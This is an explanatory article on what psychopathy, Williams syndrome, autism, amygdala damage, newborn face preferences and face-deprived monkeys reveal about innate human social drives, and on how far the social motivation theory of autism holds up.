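# What psychopathy, Williams syndrome, autism and amygdala damage reveal about human social instincts

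## How a disorder can reveal an innate social drive

Human social instincts, or innate social drives, are reactions and motivations towards other people that get their basic form from genes rather than learning. Researchers cannot ethically raise a child without one of these drives, so much of the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a disease, a missing stretch of DNA or an unusual course of development has changed a person's social behaviour. If one aspect of sociality disappears while the rest remains, that aspect may have its own mechanisms, some of which may be innate.

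Isabelle, a nine-year-old girl in NPR's *A Life Without Fear* (2010), has Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that strongly draws people to others. She asked an elderly woman she had never met if she could go home with her after they had talked for about two minutes. At the beach, she heard a stranger tell her own children they were going to Dairy Queen, then got into the family's van and buckled herself in. Her parents have tried books about strangers, videos and sticker charts, but most of the time she still tells people she has just met that she loves them.

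The other case is a convicted rapist with psychopathy. Hercz, in *Psychopaths Among Us*, a magazine profile of the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare, repeats the man's explanation of why he found it hard to feel for his victims. He knew that they were frightened, but "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." (He also said that he didn't really understand their fear, so it isn't obvious how much of his grasp of other minds was intact.)

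Isabelle seeks people out and lacks the wariness that holds most children back. The offender could name a feeling correctly but did not react to it. The two cases raise the question of whether wariness of strangers and a response to distress are separate parts of human nature that can fail independently, and whether they come from genes or experience.

### Terms for the parts of sociality

A trait that is innate in the sense used here can appear years after birth, as adult teeth do. It can also depend partly on learning. For example, genes might make people wary of anyone unfamiliar, while experience determines who counts as familiar.

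Social reward is the pleasure or motivating value of contact with other people. Social fear is wariness of people, especially strangers, as distinct from fear of objects, animals or situations. The distinction matters because the two sorts of fear can come apart. People with Williams syndrome seem socially uninhibited, yet many have enough non-social anxiety to warrant a diagnosis, according to Järvinen and Bellugi (2013), in *What does Williams syndrome reveal about the determinants of social behavior?*

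Researchers use the word "empathy" for different things. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* cites a count of 43 definitions. Suppose a colleague burns her hand on a kettle. Working out that she is in pain is cognitive empathy. Wincing or feeling distress yourself in response is affective empathy. Wanting her to be all right, and so going to find cold water, is empathic concern. These can occur separately. A torturer needs cognitive empathy to do his work, and a nurse who has treated hundreds of burns may have plenty of concern without wincing.

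### Five conditions

Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsive antisocial conduct. Genes and environment both contribute. The review *Psychopathy* (2021) estimates that it affects about 1% of the general population and up to 25% of prisoners. These figures depend on which scale researchers use and where they set the cut-off on its continuous range of scores. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) found a prevalence of 4.5% across all instruments, but 1.2% with Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An assessor using this checklist scores 20 items from 0 to 2 and usually treats a total of 30 as the cut-off.

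Williams syndrome results from the loss of one copy of about 25 to 28 genes on chromosome 7. It affects between 1 in 7,500 and 1 in 20,000 people, according to *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome*. People with the condition eagerly approach others, including strangers, but they often lack the skills to keep a conversation going or make friends.

Autism is a diverse group of developmental conditions that involve some difficulty with social interaction and communication, along with features such as a focus on details, trouble with changes of activity and unusual reactions to sensations. It has no single cause. *Autism subtypes identified using cross-species functional connectivity analyses* lists more than 100 rare mutations with large effects, as well as common genetic variants and influences before birth. WHO's *Autism* (2025) estimates that about 1 in 127 people worldwide had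 autism in 2021. A survey of eight-year-olds in 16 parts of the United States found a rate roughly four times as high, at 32.2 per 1,000, according to Science News' *Autism rates rose again. Experts explain why*.

Urbach-Wiethe disease is much rarer. It occurs only when a person inherits a faulty copy of the gene *ECM1* from each parent. *Lipoid proteinosis in a 36-year-old woman* (Abdelhamed and Thekke Veettil, 2026) reports fewer than 400 cases in the medical literature, about a quarter of them from South Africa. The disease thickens the skin and vocal cords and can calcify the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain. Patients with this damage may misjudge threats or trust strangers too readily. The most studied patient is an American woman known as S.M., who is famous for her apparent fearlessness.

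Behavioral-variant frontotemporal dementia is a degenerative brain disease that typically begins in a person's late fifties. It first impairs empathy, restraint and social conduct, while memory remains comparatively intact. *Comorbidity Between Anti-GAD65 Autoimmune Encephalitis and Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* reports a pooled incidence of about 1.2 cases per 100,000 people each year. Around 10% of patients with frontotemporal dementia of any type have a dominant pattern of inheritance, according to the review *Neurodegenerative Diseases*, and most cases have no known single-gene cause.

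### The amygdala

The amygdala comes up in research on nearly all these conditions. Each one is about the size and shape of an almond. In *Living without an Amygdala*, Amaral and Adolphs (2016) estimate that each has a volume of roughly 2 cubic centimetres and contains 12 million neurons, so the left and right together make up about 0.3% of the brain. Its wiring, however, is among the densest in the brain. Amaral and Adolphs also remark that someone has proposed a role for it in virtually every psychiatric or neurological disorder. Finding only that the amygdala looks unusual in some condition is therefore weak evidence about what has gone wrong.

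The amygdala has several parts, two of which matter here. The basolateral amygdala links things a person or animal perceives to their value and consequences. The central-medial amygdala drives fast defensive reactions, such as freezing or fleeing. When a rat learns that a tone comes before an electric shock, roughly speaking, the basolateral part connects the tone with the shock and the central-medial part makes the rat freeze.

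Much of the evidence for this division of labour comes from deliberate lesions in rats, but Urbach-Wiethe disease can cause similarly selective damage in people. Scans in *Paradoxical Facilitation of Working Memory after Basolateral Amygdala Damage* showed calcified tissue in the basolateral amygdala of three South African patients, while the central-medial part seemed unaffected. By contrast, Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters* (2026) reports that almost the whole amygdala had calcified in S.M. "Amygdala damage" can therefore mean quite different injuries, even within one disease.

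### What a dissociation can prove

Researchers draw conclusions from such cases mainly by looking for dissociations, in which one ability fails and another survives. Suppose a researcher gives two tests to a comparison group and two groups of patients. In the first test, people name the feeling in a face, and in the second, they pick out strangers who deserve caution. The scores here are invented.

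| Group | Naming feelings (%) | Judging strangers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100 | 100 |
| X | 100 | 55 |
| Y | 60 | 95 |

If the researcher has tested only group X, the result is a single dissociation. X may have lost a separate ability to judge strangers, but its scores could be the same if there were only one ability and the strangers test were harder.

To see why, suppose a person has an amount *s* of that one ability, from 0 to a normal level of 1, and each test requires an amount *d*. The person's score is 100 × *s*/*d*, capped at 100. If naming feelings requires 0.5 and judging strangers requires 1, someone with *s* = 0.55 has more than enough ability to score 100 on naming feelings, but scores only 55 on judging strangers. These are group X's scores, and the model produces them without a separate ability for judging strangers.

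Group Y doesn't fit this explanation. Its score of 60 for naming feelings implies *s* = 0.3, which should give 30 for judging strangers, but Y scores 95. Changing the difficulty of the tests doesn't help. X beats Y at naming feelings, so X must have more of the supposed single ability and should do at least as well as Y at judging strangers, but X does far worse. This crossed pattern is called a double dissociation. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a formal proof that it rules out a single source, provided that more of the source never lowers either score. The textbook example comes from language, where damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding.

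Ruling out a single source for two abilities does not show that each has its own self-contained module. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduces a double dissociation between memory for words and memory for locations with a model that has no dedicated module for either, mostly by changing which features of the material the model encodes. Something in the model has to differ between the two tasks, but it need not be a separate system. Inferring modules is even harder to justify for conditions present from early life, because a developmental disorder does not remove a ready-made module from an otherwise normal mind.

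Real groups also differ less cleanly than X and Y. The obvious candidates for the table are autism and psychopathy. Many researchers associate autism with reduced cognitive and intact affective empathy, and psychopathy with the reverse. The claim about psychopathy is shaky. Two meta-analyses cited in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* found significant deficits in both kinds of empathy, with the affective deficit only slightly larger. A difference in test difficulty might produce a gap like that.

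Even a clean double dissociation would not settle whether a social drive is innate. A stroke can destroy the ability to read while sparing speech, yet nobody thinks humans evolved a part of the brain specifically for reading. Evidence for innateness has to come from elsewhere, such as a known genetic cause, appearance very early in life, or a similar reaction in other species. Williams syndrome is valuable because its genetic cause is known, although a gene can affect sociability indirectly in many ways.

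### Where natural experiments mislead

Researchers studying these disorders can't choose how many subjects to test or what to change in them, as they would in an ordinary experiment, and the conditions that disease creates are usually poorly suited to research. The social neuroscientist Jack van Honk works with the largest known cluster of people with Urbach-Wiethe disease, in South Africa. Colleagues had located 34 of them, but Nautilus reports that only a handful of women remained after his team excluded people with complications such as alcoholism. In a group that small, one unusual person can create an apparent effect or hide a real one.

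Amygdala damage also never occurs in isolation. Encephalitis, a more common cause than Urbach-Wiethe disease, also injures other tissue, as *Memory and Self* points out. Urbach-Wiethe disease is more selective, but it can cause epilepsy, and it leaves people with hoarse voices and visible skin changes that often set them apart in their communities. A lifetime of looking and sounding different could change how someone treats strangers, independently of the amygdala damage. The best check would be to study people who have the disease but an intact amygdala. Such people are scarce, but Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2023), in *How can key findings from patients with Urbach-Wiethe Disease*, describe a 19-year-old man with the mutation and no significant calcification so far.

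It is harder to check whether the rest of the brain has compensated for the damage. Calcification probably spreads through the amygdala gradually over childhood and adolescence, according to *Unimpaired discrimination of fearful prosody after amygdala lesion*, a study of twin sisters with the disease, so the rest of the brain has years to adapt. A patient who passes a test may be relying on other brain regions, so passing doesn't show that the lost tissue normally plays no part. Early damage can also do more harm than late damage if the tissue is needed to learn a skill. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* raises this possibility because people whose amygdala damage came later in life recognise fearful faces normally, while S.M., whose damage came early, does not.

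Low general ability mainly complicates the evidence from developmental conditions. Mean IQ in Williams syndrome is 50 to 60, and 39.6% of US eight-year-olds with autism also had an intellectual disability in a survey summarised by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). A child who walks off with a stranger might lack social fear, or might not understand why strangers can be dangerous. Researchers usually address this by including a comparison group with similar difficulties. For example, *Everybody in the world is my friend* compared parents' reports on 64 children with Williams syndrome with reports on 31 children with Down syndrome and 27 typically developing children. Low ability is less of a concern for the three South African patients in the amygdala study, because their IQs, from 84 to 97, were close to those of their controls.

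Finally, clinicians can confirm Williams syndrome and Urbach-Wiethe disease with a genetic test, but they diagnose psychopathy and autism from behaviour, which makes some findings partly circular. Hare's checklist includes points for callousness and lack of empathy, so high scorers are expected to be callous, and the informative results come from other measures. A related problem with frontotemporal dementia is that a patient can qualify for a diagnosis with empathy intact. According to *Mapping the clinical correlates of brain hypoperfusion in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, a diagnosis of the possible behavioral variant requires three of six core features, and loss of empathy is only one of them.

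The difficulty with autism is that the label probably covers several conditions. Litman, Sauerwald and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism reveals underlying genetic programs*, sorted 5,392 people into four classes by their traits. The classes differed in genetics and in the age at which signs appeared. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* treats these differences as evidence that the category combines conditions with no shared basis in the brain. An average score for autistic people on a test of social reward may therefore describe none of the four classes well.

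## Finding faces and eyes from birth

Before an infant can enjoy people, fear them or care about them, it has to pick them out from their surroundings. Newborns see poorly, and even a one-month-old can make out little more of a nearby face than the hairline and vague dark areas around the eyes and mouth. Genes might still build a detailed model of the human face, but a much cruder mechanism could be enough to start the infant learning.

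Some part of the newborn's brain may respond to a simple pattern, such as two dark blobs above a third, and turn the eyes towards it. Few things around a cot produce that pattern, but a parent leaning over it does so many times a day. The infant would therefore spend a lot of time looking at faces, giving the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, many examples from which to learn what faces have in common and how they differ. To learn what gaze and expressions mean, the infant must also connect them with what happens next, for example that a smile often comes before being picked up. Mistakes would do little harm, because a newborn who stares at a similar pattern, such as an electrical socket, loses only a few seconds.

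On this account, people are born with a reaction to a few blobs, and nearly everything else an adult knows about faces comes from experience.

### Two mechanisms in the first months

*CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) proposed two mechanisms. CONSPEC, named after conspecifics (members of the same species), contains information about how the parts of a face are arranged and works without any exposure to faces. CONLERN learns what conspecifics look like. Morton and Johnson suspected that CONLERN was ordinary visual learning, which specialises in faces only because infants look at them so much.

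The theory was meant to resolve a contradiction. In 1975, Goren, Sarty and Wu moved a drawing of a face in front of newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The infants turned their heads and eyes farther to follow it than to follow a scrambled face or a blank outline. But other researchers had found no preference for faces at one month and a clear one at two months, which suggested that infants learn the preference. Psychologists largely ignored the newborn result.

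Morton and Johnson's team repeated the experiment with 24 newborns, who were 37 minutes old on average. The experimenter moved a head-sized white shape slowly along an arc without knowing which pattern the infant saw on it. The infants' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank shape through 21. Of the 27-degree difference between the face and the blank, 19 degrees came from the presence of features and only 8 from their arrangement.

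Morton and Johnson doubted that the infants could have learned about faces in 37 minutes. The delivery staff in the 1975 study wore partial face masks. In two later groups of newborns, older infants showed no stronger preference than younger ones, and the correlation with age was negative in both groups.

The team then gave older infants two tests. In the looking test, infants saw one pattern at a time, straight ahead, and the researchers timed how long they looked. In the tracking test, infants sat on an adult's lap in a slowly rotating chair and had to turn their head and eyes to keep the pattern in view.

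| Age | Tracks a face farther than other patterns | Looks longer at a face |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | Yes | No |
| 10 weeks | No | Yes |
| 19 weeks | No | No |

The results at 5 and 10 weeks cross over like a double dissociation, with two ages in place of two groups of patients, so a single mechanism that grew steadily stronger could not produce them. Morton and Johnson concluded that CONSPEC drives tracking and fades at about the time CONLERN takes control of looking. When they split the youngest group, infants of 23 to 30 days still tracked the face farther than two of the three other patterns, while those of 34 to 43 days did not. That would put the fading between four and six weeks, although the two subgroups had only 21 and 17 infants. (By 19 weeks, the still drawing may just have become boring. When the researchers made its features move, infants of about this age preferred the face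 again.)

The two mechanisms need not be connected inside the brain. In the simplest version of the theory, CONSPEC points the infant at faces and CONLERN learns from whatever the infant is looking at. Morton and Johnson also allowed that CONSPEC might signal the cortex to learn whenever a face appears.

The idea came from research on newly hatched chicks, which become attached to the first conspicuous object they see. In a laboratory this can be a rotating red box, but in nature it is nearly always the mother hen. *The two-process theory of face processing* (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2014) explains why. Chicks raised in the dark prefer to approach the head and neck of a stuffed hen, with the features in the right places, and the head of another species of bird attracts them just as well. Researchers have separated this initial preference from the attachment mechanism by damaging one region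 of the forebrain, which severely impairs a chick's attachment to a red box but leaves the preference intact.

In humans the evidence is less direct. Johnson and colleagues think newborns find faces using a route below the cortex. This route runs through the superior colliculus, which helps direct the eyes, and on to the amygdala. In one experiment, newborns with one eye patched preferred face-like patterns only in the outer half of the visual field, which feeds this route more strongly. The visual cortex is also immature at birth. But some neuroscientists deny that primates have such a visual route to the amygdala. The amygdala's role in attention to eyes is easier to study in adults such as S.M., who rarely looks at people's eyes unprompted.

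### A face detector or a liking for top-heavy patterns

Newborns might follow a drawing of a face only because it is easy to see, with large features and strong contrast. Kleiner tested this in 1987 with a hybrid image that had the contrast of a face at each level of detail, from coarse to fine, but the arrangement of light and dark of a lattice. If visibility were all that mattered, newborns should have looked at the hybrid as much as the face, but they looked at the face 69% of the time. Morton and Johnson took this as evidence for CONSPEC, though Kleiner did not.

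Another explanation, which has held up better, is that newborns prefer any bounded shape with more elements in its upper half. A face qualifies because it has two eyes above one mouth, but so do many patterns that look nothing like a face. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* calls this explanation domain-general and the idea of a specific preference for faces domain-specific. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that by three months, infants no longer prefer top-heavy geometric patterns and prefer only faces.

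Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, tested the two explanations against each other. Under light from above, eyes and mouths lie in shadow, so a face detector should respond to dark patches on a lighter surface. A detector of top-heavy patterns should respond regardless of colour. The researchers showed newborns aged 13 to 168 hours a head shape with three squares, upright on one screen and upside down on another. With black squares on a white head, the infants looked longer at the upright version. With white squares on a black head they had no preference, although the pattern was just as top-heavy.

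Perhaps the infants hadn't explored the dark heads properly. To check, the researchers put a small black square inside each white square, which made it look a little like an eye with a pupil. The preference returned. The 12 newborns in this version looked at the upright pattern an average of 17.3 times and at the inverted one 12.1 times.

This is good evidence against a pure top-heavy bias, but it doesn't establish that newborns have a template of two eyes and a mouth. In one of the 1991 experiments, 41 newborns tracked three squares arranged like a face no farther than the same squares upside down. The only pattern they tracked farther was a more detailed drawing. Johnson and colleagues still regard two patterns as possible triggers: dark blobs where the eyes and mouth would be, or a raised surface with more dark areas in its upper half.

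Choosing between these explanations may matter less than it seems for the question of innate social drives. Farroni and colleagues point out that a bias is useful if it draws infants to faces in the surroundings where they live, even if the pattern it favors looks little like a face. Faces also don't have to attract more attention than everything else. Morton and Johnson found that a checkerboard designed to suit newborn vision attracted far more attention than their drawing of a face.

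Newborns also seem sensitive to where a face is looking. In *Eye contact detection in humans from birth* (2002), Farroni's team showed infants aged two to five days faces with direct and averted gaze, and the infants preferred the faces that looked at them. In a second experiment, four-month-olds had a stronger electrical brain response to faces with direct gaze. Johnson and colleagues suggest that newborns may prefer direct gaze just because a blurry face looking straight ahead better matches the crude pattern, rather than because they are born wanting eye contact. They also cite a study that found no preference for fearful faces at birth, and think infants may become sensitive to threatening expressions through experience during the first year.

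In 2017, Reid and colleagues reported that fetuses in the last trimester react to the face-like pattern. Even a few minutes of practice with faces could not explain such a reaction, but the finding is disputed. One recent review, *Face detection mechanisms*, lists it as a reported result, while another, *Face processing in animal models*, says only that the preference might exist before birth. The case for an innate bias doesn't depend on this finding, because newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns.

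### Monkeys raised without faces

Two teams have raised macaques without letting them see a face, then shown them faces, and the teams came to opposite conclusions.

Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When they then saw photographs, they preferred faces, both human and monkey, and could tell individual faces of either species apart. Sugita then let each monkey see only humans or only monkeys for a month. Afterwards, each monkey could readily distinguish faces of the species it had seen, but had great difficulty telling apart faces of the other species.

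Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, tested whether macaques raised without seeing faces would develop face patches, areas of the visual cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. Normal macaques aren't born with these patches but have them by about 200 days. The researchers raised three macaques by hand and wore welders' masks to hide their own faces. The monkeys had toys, moving fur-covered surrogates and several play sessions a day, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain.

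The four comparison monkeys had strong face patches in the same places in every scan, while the deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent face patches or none. The deprived monkeys' visual cortex was otherwise mostly normal, with patches for bodies, scenes and especially hands, which were probably the most interesting things they saw. When the researchers tracked the monkeys' gaze on 19 pictures with clearly visible faces and hands, all four comparison monkeys looked more at the faces and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that looking at faces is not innate either.

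Part of the conflict may come from different readings of Sugita's results. According to Arcaro and colleagues, his deprived monkeys looked more at faces than at objects on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither was their ability to tell faces apart. Johnson and colleagues describe the same monkeys as having a clear preference for faces, and think their lack of preference for their own species is what a crude detector would produce. With so few animals, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence either way.

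The comparisons also differed, with Sugita testing faces against objects and Arcaro's main analysis testing them against hands. People wearing gloves had fed and played with Arcaro's monkeys all their lives, so a strong learned pull towards hands could easily have outweighed a weak innate pull towards faces. The gaze results therefore don't show that faces had no pull at all.

Timing might matter too. Arcaro's deprived monkeys saw no pictures of faces until they were over 90 days old. If macaques have a reflex like the one that seems to fade in human infants within weeks, it could have disappeared by then because the monkeys had no faces to learn from. This can't explain why Sugita's monkeys, which were even older, still had the preference. Arcaro and colleagues anticipated the argument, replying that a predisposition that needs experience to persist is weak and hard to distinguish from learning.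 That is a fair objection to testing the idea in older animals, but it is weaker against the newborn experiments, in which the infants had hardly any experience to learn from.

The missing face patches are the more solid finding, and they fit the two-process theory well. If the cortex learns from what an infant looks at, an infant that never sees a face should not develop cortex specialised for faces. This learning may also have a deadline, as *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that the monkeys' face-selective regions never reached normal strength, even after the monkeys were allowed to see faces.

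*Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* found face-selective responses in the fusiform gyrus, the usual location in humans, when people blind from birth explored 3D-printed faces with their fingers. They had presumably touched faces before, so experience of some kind may still be necessary, but it doesn't have to be visual. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained an image-recognition program on pictures with all the faces removed. It still developed face-selective units, although these were less specialised than usual, and it was not significantly worse at telling faces apart. General visual learning can evidently produce much of the ability to distinguish faces without an innate template or any examples, so if Sugita's monkeys could distinguish them, that is little evidence of instinct.

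### Eye-looking in infants later diagnosed with autism

If a reflex starts social learning and the cortex then takes over, development could go wrong at either stage. Researchers can look for this in autism by following infants from before anyone knows which of them will have it.

*Attention to eyes is present but in decline in 2–6-month-old infants* (Jones and Klin, 2013) reported on 110 infants, 59 of whom were at higher risk of autism because an older sibling had it. At ten ages between 2 and 24 months, the infants watched videos of a caregiver while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. Thirteen were later diagnosed with autism. Only two of these were girls, so the main analysis compared the 11 boys with autism to 25 typically developing boys.

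At first, the boys with autism looked at eyes about as much as the typical group did, although Jones and Klin had expected them to look less from the start. Between two and six months, the share of time spent looking at eyes rose by 3.6 percentage points a month in the typical group and fell by 4.8 in the autism group. By 24 months, the boys with autism looked at eyes about half as much as the others and at objects about twice as much. Those with a steeper decline tended to have more severe social difficulties later (a correlation of −0.75, though with only 11 boys the plausible range is −0.27 to −0.93).

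These numbers are small for such an influential result. Jones and Klin checked it on six more boys, and all six followed the expected course, which would happen by chance about once in 64 attempts. Other teams' results support a decline in social attention but disagree about when it starts. *Infant Neural Sensitivity to Dynamic Eye Gaze* noted that at-risk infants had mostly scanned social scenes normally in their first year. *Reduced engagement with social stimuli in 6-month-old infants* (Jones, Venema and colleagues, 2016) found a difference by six months in infants who later had autism. *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* describes a study of live interaction in which such infants looked at an adult's face less and less, and by 12 months looked at it less than typical infants did. In another study it covers, the gap was widest when the adult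 spoke to the infants or tickled them, and smaller during singing or play with a toy. This suggests that the infants could still find faces but looked at them less in unpredictable situations.

The decline fits the idea that the reflex is intact in autism but the learned system fails to take over properly. Jones and Klin favour this reading and consider it hopeful, since treatment could build on the existing reflex. But they didn't test the reflex. Their youngest infants were two months old, and Morton and Johnson estimate that the newborn tracking preference has faded by then. Normal eye-looking at two months could come from what remains of the reflex or from early learning, and it might not reveal a subtle problem present at birth. Di Giorgio, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2021), in *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants*, describe two possibilities. The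 deficit could be present from birth and deprive the learning system of examples, or it could begin when that system takes over, at around two to three months. Their finding of unusual attention in high-risk infants at four months is compatible with either. Tests of newborns who are later diagnosed with autism could distinguish the two.

Even a failed handover could have several causes. Eyes might not be rewarding enough to keep an infant's attention, or they might be unpleasant to look at. Researchers still disagree about which is true of autistic people.

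### What twins add

Genes still influence how much a child looks at eyes, though learning may take over from the reflex. *The developing visual system* describes a 2017 study by Constantino and colleagues of how twins aged 18 to 24 months watched social scenes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, identical twins matched each other at 0.91 and fraternal twins at 0.35. Attention to the eyes and mouth was the most heritable feature, and it is also what differs in toddlers with autism. A separate study of five-month-olds attributed 57% of the variation in preference for eyes to genes.

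The toddler correlations are surprisingly far apart. By a common rule of thumb, heritability is twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. Here that gives 2 × (0.91 − 0.35) = 1.12, which is impossible because genes can't explain more than 100% of the variation. Chance may have exaggerated the difference, or the trait may depend on particular combinations of genes, which identical twins share completely and fraternal twins usually don't.

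High heritability also doesn't make eye-looking an instinct, because heritability measures how far genes explain the differences between people. Reading ability is substantially heritable even though it is learned, while having two legs is innate but has a heritability close to zero, because most people with fewer lost them to accidents or disease. Genes might affect eye-looking through a specific interest in eyes, but also through eyesight, the control of attention or how quickly an infant learns. Their effects may also differ between settings. In *Dissociable genetic influences on eye movements*, Portugal, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found separable genetic influences on how infant twins viewed abstract and naturalistic social scenes.

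## Reward from other people and the dispute over autism

Infants keep looking at faces after the newborn reflex fades, presumably because they enjoy it. According to the social motivation theory of autism, autistic people find others less rewarding from early in life, and this causes many of their later social difficulties. Geraldine Dawson and other psychologists developed the idea in the early 2000s, and Chevallier, Kohls and colleagues (2012) set out the standard version in *The Social Motivation Theory of Autism*.

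There is good evidence that autistic people look at others less. The evidence that they find others less rewarding is much weaker, and many autistic people say it isn't true of them.

### From weak reward to weak skills

Suppose an infant gets little pleasure from other people's smiles. She looks at people less and at toys more, so she gets less practice at following someone's gaze or guessing what they are about to do. After a few years, she is worse than other children at working out what people think. On this account, weak social reward causes her poor cognitive empathy. In an older rival theory, children lose interest in people because they can't make sense of them.

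Chevallier and colleagues divide social motivation into three parts. Orienting means paying attention to people ahead of other things. Seeking and liking means making an effort to be with people and enjoying their company. Maintaining means working to keep a relationship going, for example by hiding your disappointment at a friend's present. They argue that autism reduces all three.

They apply this only to affiliation, roughly the drive to make friends and cooperate. They think attachment to parents and sexual interest evolved under different pressures, and that autism leaves both intact. Autistic children respond much as other children do when a caregiver leaves and returns, and surveys find that autistic people want romantic partners even when they struggle to approach them. If they are right, social reward involves more than one drive. Autistic people who long for friends are then counterexamples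 to the theory, but those who long only for a partner are not.

The theory's riskiest prediction is that "all or nearly all" autistic people have low social motivation. Chevallier and colleagues expect only some to have poor cognitive empathy, because it comes late in the theory's causal chain.

### Looking at people and working to see them

Hedger, Dubey and Chakrabarti (2020), in *Social orienting and social seeking behaviors in ASD*, pooled the behavioural experiments on orienting and seeking. The orienting experiments had 2,546 autistic and 2,649 non-autistic participants, most of them children or adolescents. Typically, an eye-tracker recorded how long they looked at people when they could also look at something else, such as objects or moving patterns.

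The autistic participants looked at people less, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.50. The two groups' averages therefore differed by half a standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within a group. The gap fell to 0.35 after adjusting for studies that probably went unpublished. The gap was no smaller in studies that matched the groups on IQ, so low general ability doesn't seem to explain it.

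The gap was largest, at 0.76, when the scene showed people interacting with each other. This might be because such scenes offer the most social reward. But Hedger and colleagues suggest that autistic people may have trouble keeping track of several people at once, or may dislike scenes of groups because they have had bad experiences in groups.

In the seeking experiments, participants had to do something to see a person. There were far fewer of these experiments, with 448 autistic and 497 non-autistic participants. The overall gap between the groups was only 0.24, and it varied with the task, as the table shows. The gaps are adjusted for any difference in how hard the groups worked for non-social rewards.

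| Measure of seeking | Gap (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Choosing an option that leads to people over one that leads to objects | 0.65 |
| Pressing a button repeatedly to see more | 0.29 |
| Accuracy when a correct response earns a reward | 0.11 |
| Speed when a fast response earns a reward | −0.04 |

Only the gap for choices was clearly different from zero. The gap was also only 0.04 in experiments that matched the groups on non-verbal IQ, compared with 0.51 in those that didn't. This seems to count against the theory, because some of the apparent lack of interest may be difficulty with the task. However, there were only 28 results, and neither pattern remained when Hedger and colleagues analysed several such factors together.

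Even the result for choices is ambiguous. A boy who picks a video of a train over one of a smiling woman may find the woman dull, or he may just love trains. The eye-tracking results are ambiguous for the same reason, because looking longer at the train leaves him less time to look at her.

Hedger and colleagues didn't pool the research on maintaining relationships because the methods were too varied. Chevallier and colleagues describe an experiment in which children rated a drawing by the experimenter. Autistic children gave much the same rating whether or not she was there to hear it. In another study, autistic adults did not give more to charity when they were being watched. Perhaps the autistic participants cared less about being liked, but flattery also requires working out what the other person would like to hear, so poor cognitive empathy could produce the same result. The children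 who got less pleasure from social situations also flattered less, which favours the motivational explanation.

These gaps are too small to fit the prediction that nearly all autistic people have low social motivation. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about 31% of autistic people score above the non-autistic average when the gap is 0.50, and about 40% do when it is 0.24. For only 5% to score above that average, the gap would have to be about 1.64. Imprecise tests make gaps look smaller, but noise would have to make up over 90% of the variation in scores within each group to shrink a true gap of 1.64 to 0.50, which seems unlikely for eye-tracking.

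### Smiles, coins and special interests in the brain

If autistic people find company less rewarding, their brain's reward system should respond less to people. It should still respond normally to other rewards if the problem is specifically social.

*Evaluation of the Social Motivation Hypothesis of Autism* (2018) pooled 13 brain-imaging studies with 259 autistic and 246 non-autistic participants. The autistic group had weaker responses to social rewards in the striatum, a deep brain structure central to reward (*d* = −0.25). Their responses to non-social rewards were weaker by almost the same amount (−0.22). But they responded more strongly than the comparison group to things that autistic people often have an intense interest in (0.42, plausible range 0.07 to 0.78).

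Many of the pooled studies were small and used different tasks. In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in autism spectrum disorders* (2023), Baumeister, Moessnang and colleagues gave the same two tasks to 212 autistic and 181 non-autistic people aged 7 to 30. An arrow signalled when a fast button press could earn a reward. The reward was a picture of a smiling woman in one task and a picture of a two-euro or two-pound coin in the other.

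While waiting for a possible reward, the autistic group had weaker activity in the lower part of the striatum (*d* = −0.39 on the left and −0.44 on the right). The difference was not significantly larger for smiles than for money. When the reward arrived, the autistic group responded slightly more, but this was not significant after correction for the number of tests. They were about as fast and accurate as the comparison group. So the difference seems to be in wanting rewards more than in liking them, and it applies to money too. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that their results don't support a problem specific to social reward.

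One response is to broaden the theory so that autism affects reward in general, which is the version *Evaluation of the Social Motivation Hypothesis of Autism* favours. This fits the scans better, but it doesn't by itself explain why autistic people have so much more trouble with friendship than with, say, saving money. Benjamin Yerys, a psychologist who worked on the meta-analysis, suggests in The Transmitter's *Reward system differences may underlie multiple autism features* that intense interests may be so rewarding that they gradually crowd out social contact. A child with an intense interest in dinosaurs could then spend most of her time on them even if she enjoyed people about as much as other children do.

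Some results do point to a specifically social problem. Unruh and Mosconi (2026), in *Reward processing differences in autism*, say the best support comes from a study that used pictures chosen for each participant. A part of the prefrontal cortex involved in reward responded less strongly to familiar faces in the autistic group than in the other participants, but about as strongly to their favourite objects. Several experiments have found that autistic people learn more slowly from social rewards than from money, although others have found problems with non-social feedback too.

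A picture of a smiling stranger is also a poor substitute for a friend. *Reward responsiveness in autism and autistic traits* used a social reward that was more relevant to participants. The autistic group behaved like the others and had stronger brain and bodily responses to both social and non-social rewards. Real company might also be rewarding but overwhelming. Unruh and Mosconi describe an experiment with touch and flavoured drinks in which autistic participants had unusually strong responses in sensory areas of the brain, but not in the reward system. People are unpredictable, and they move, talk and touch at the same time, so someone who enjoys company could still avoid a party because of the noise.

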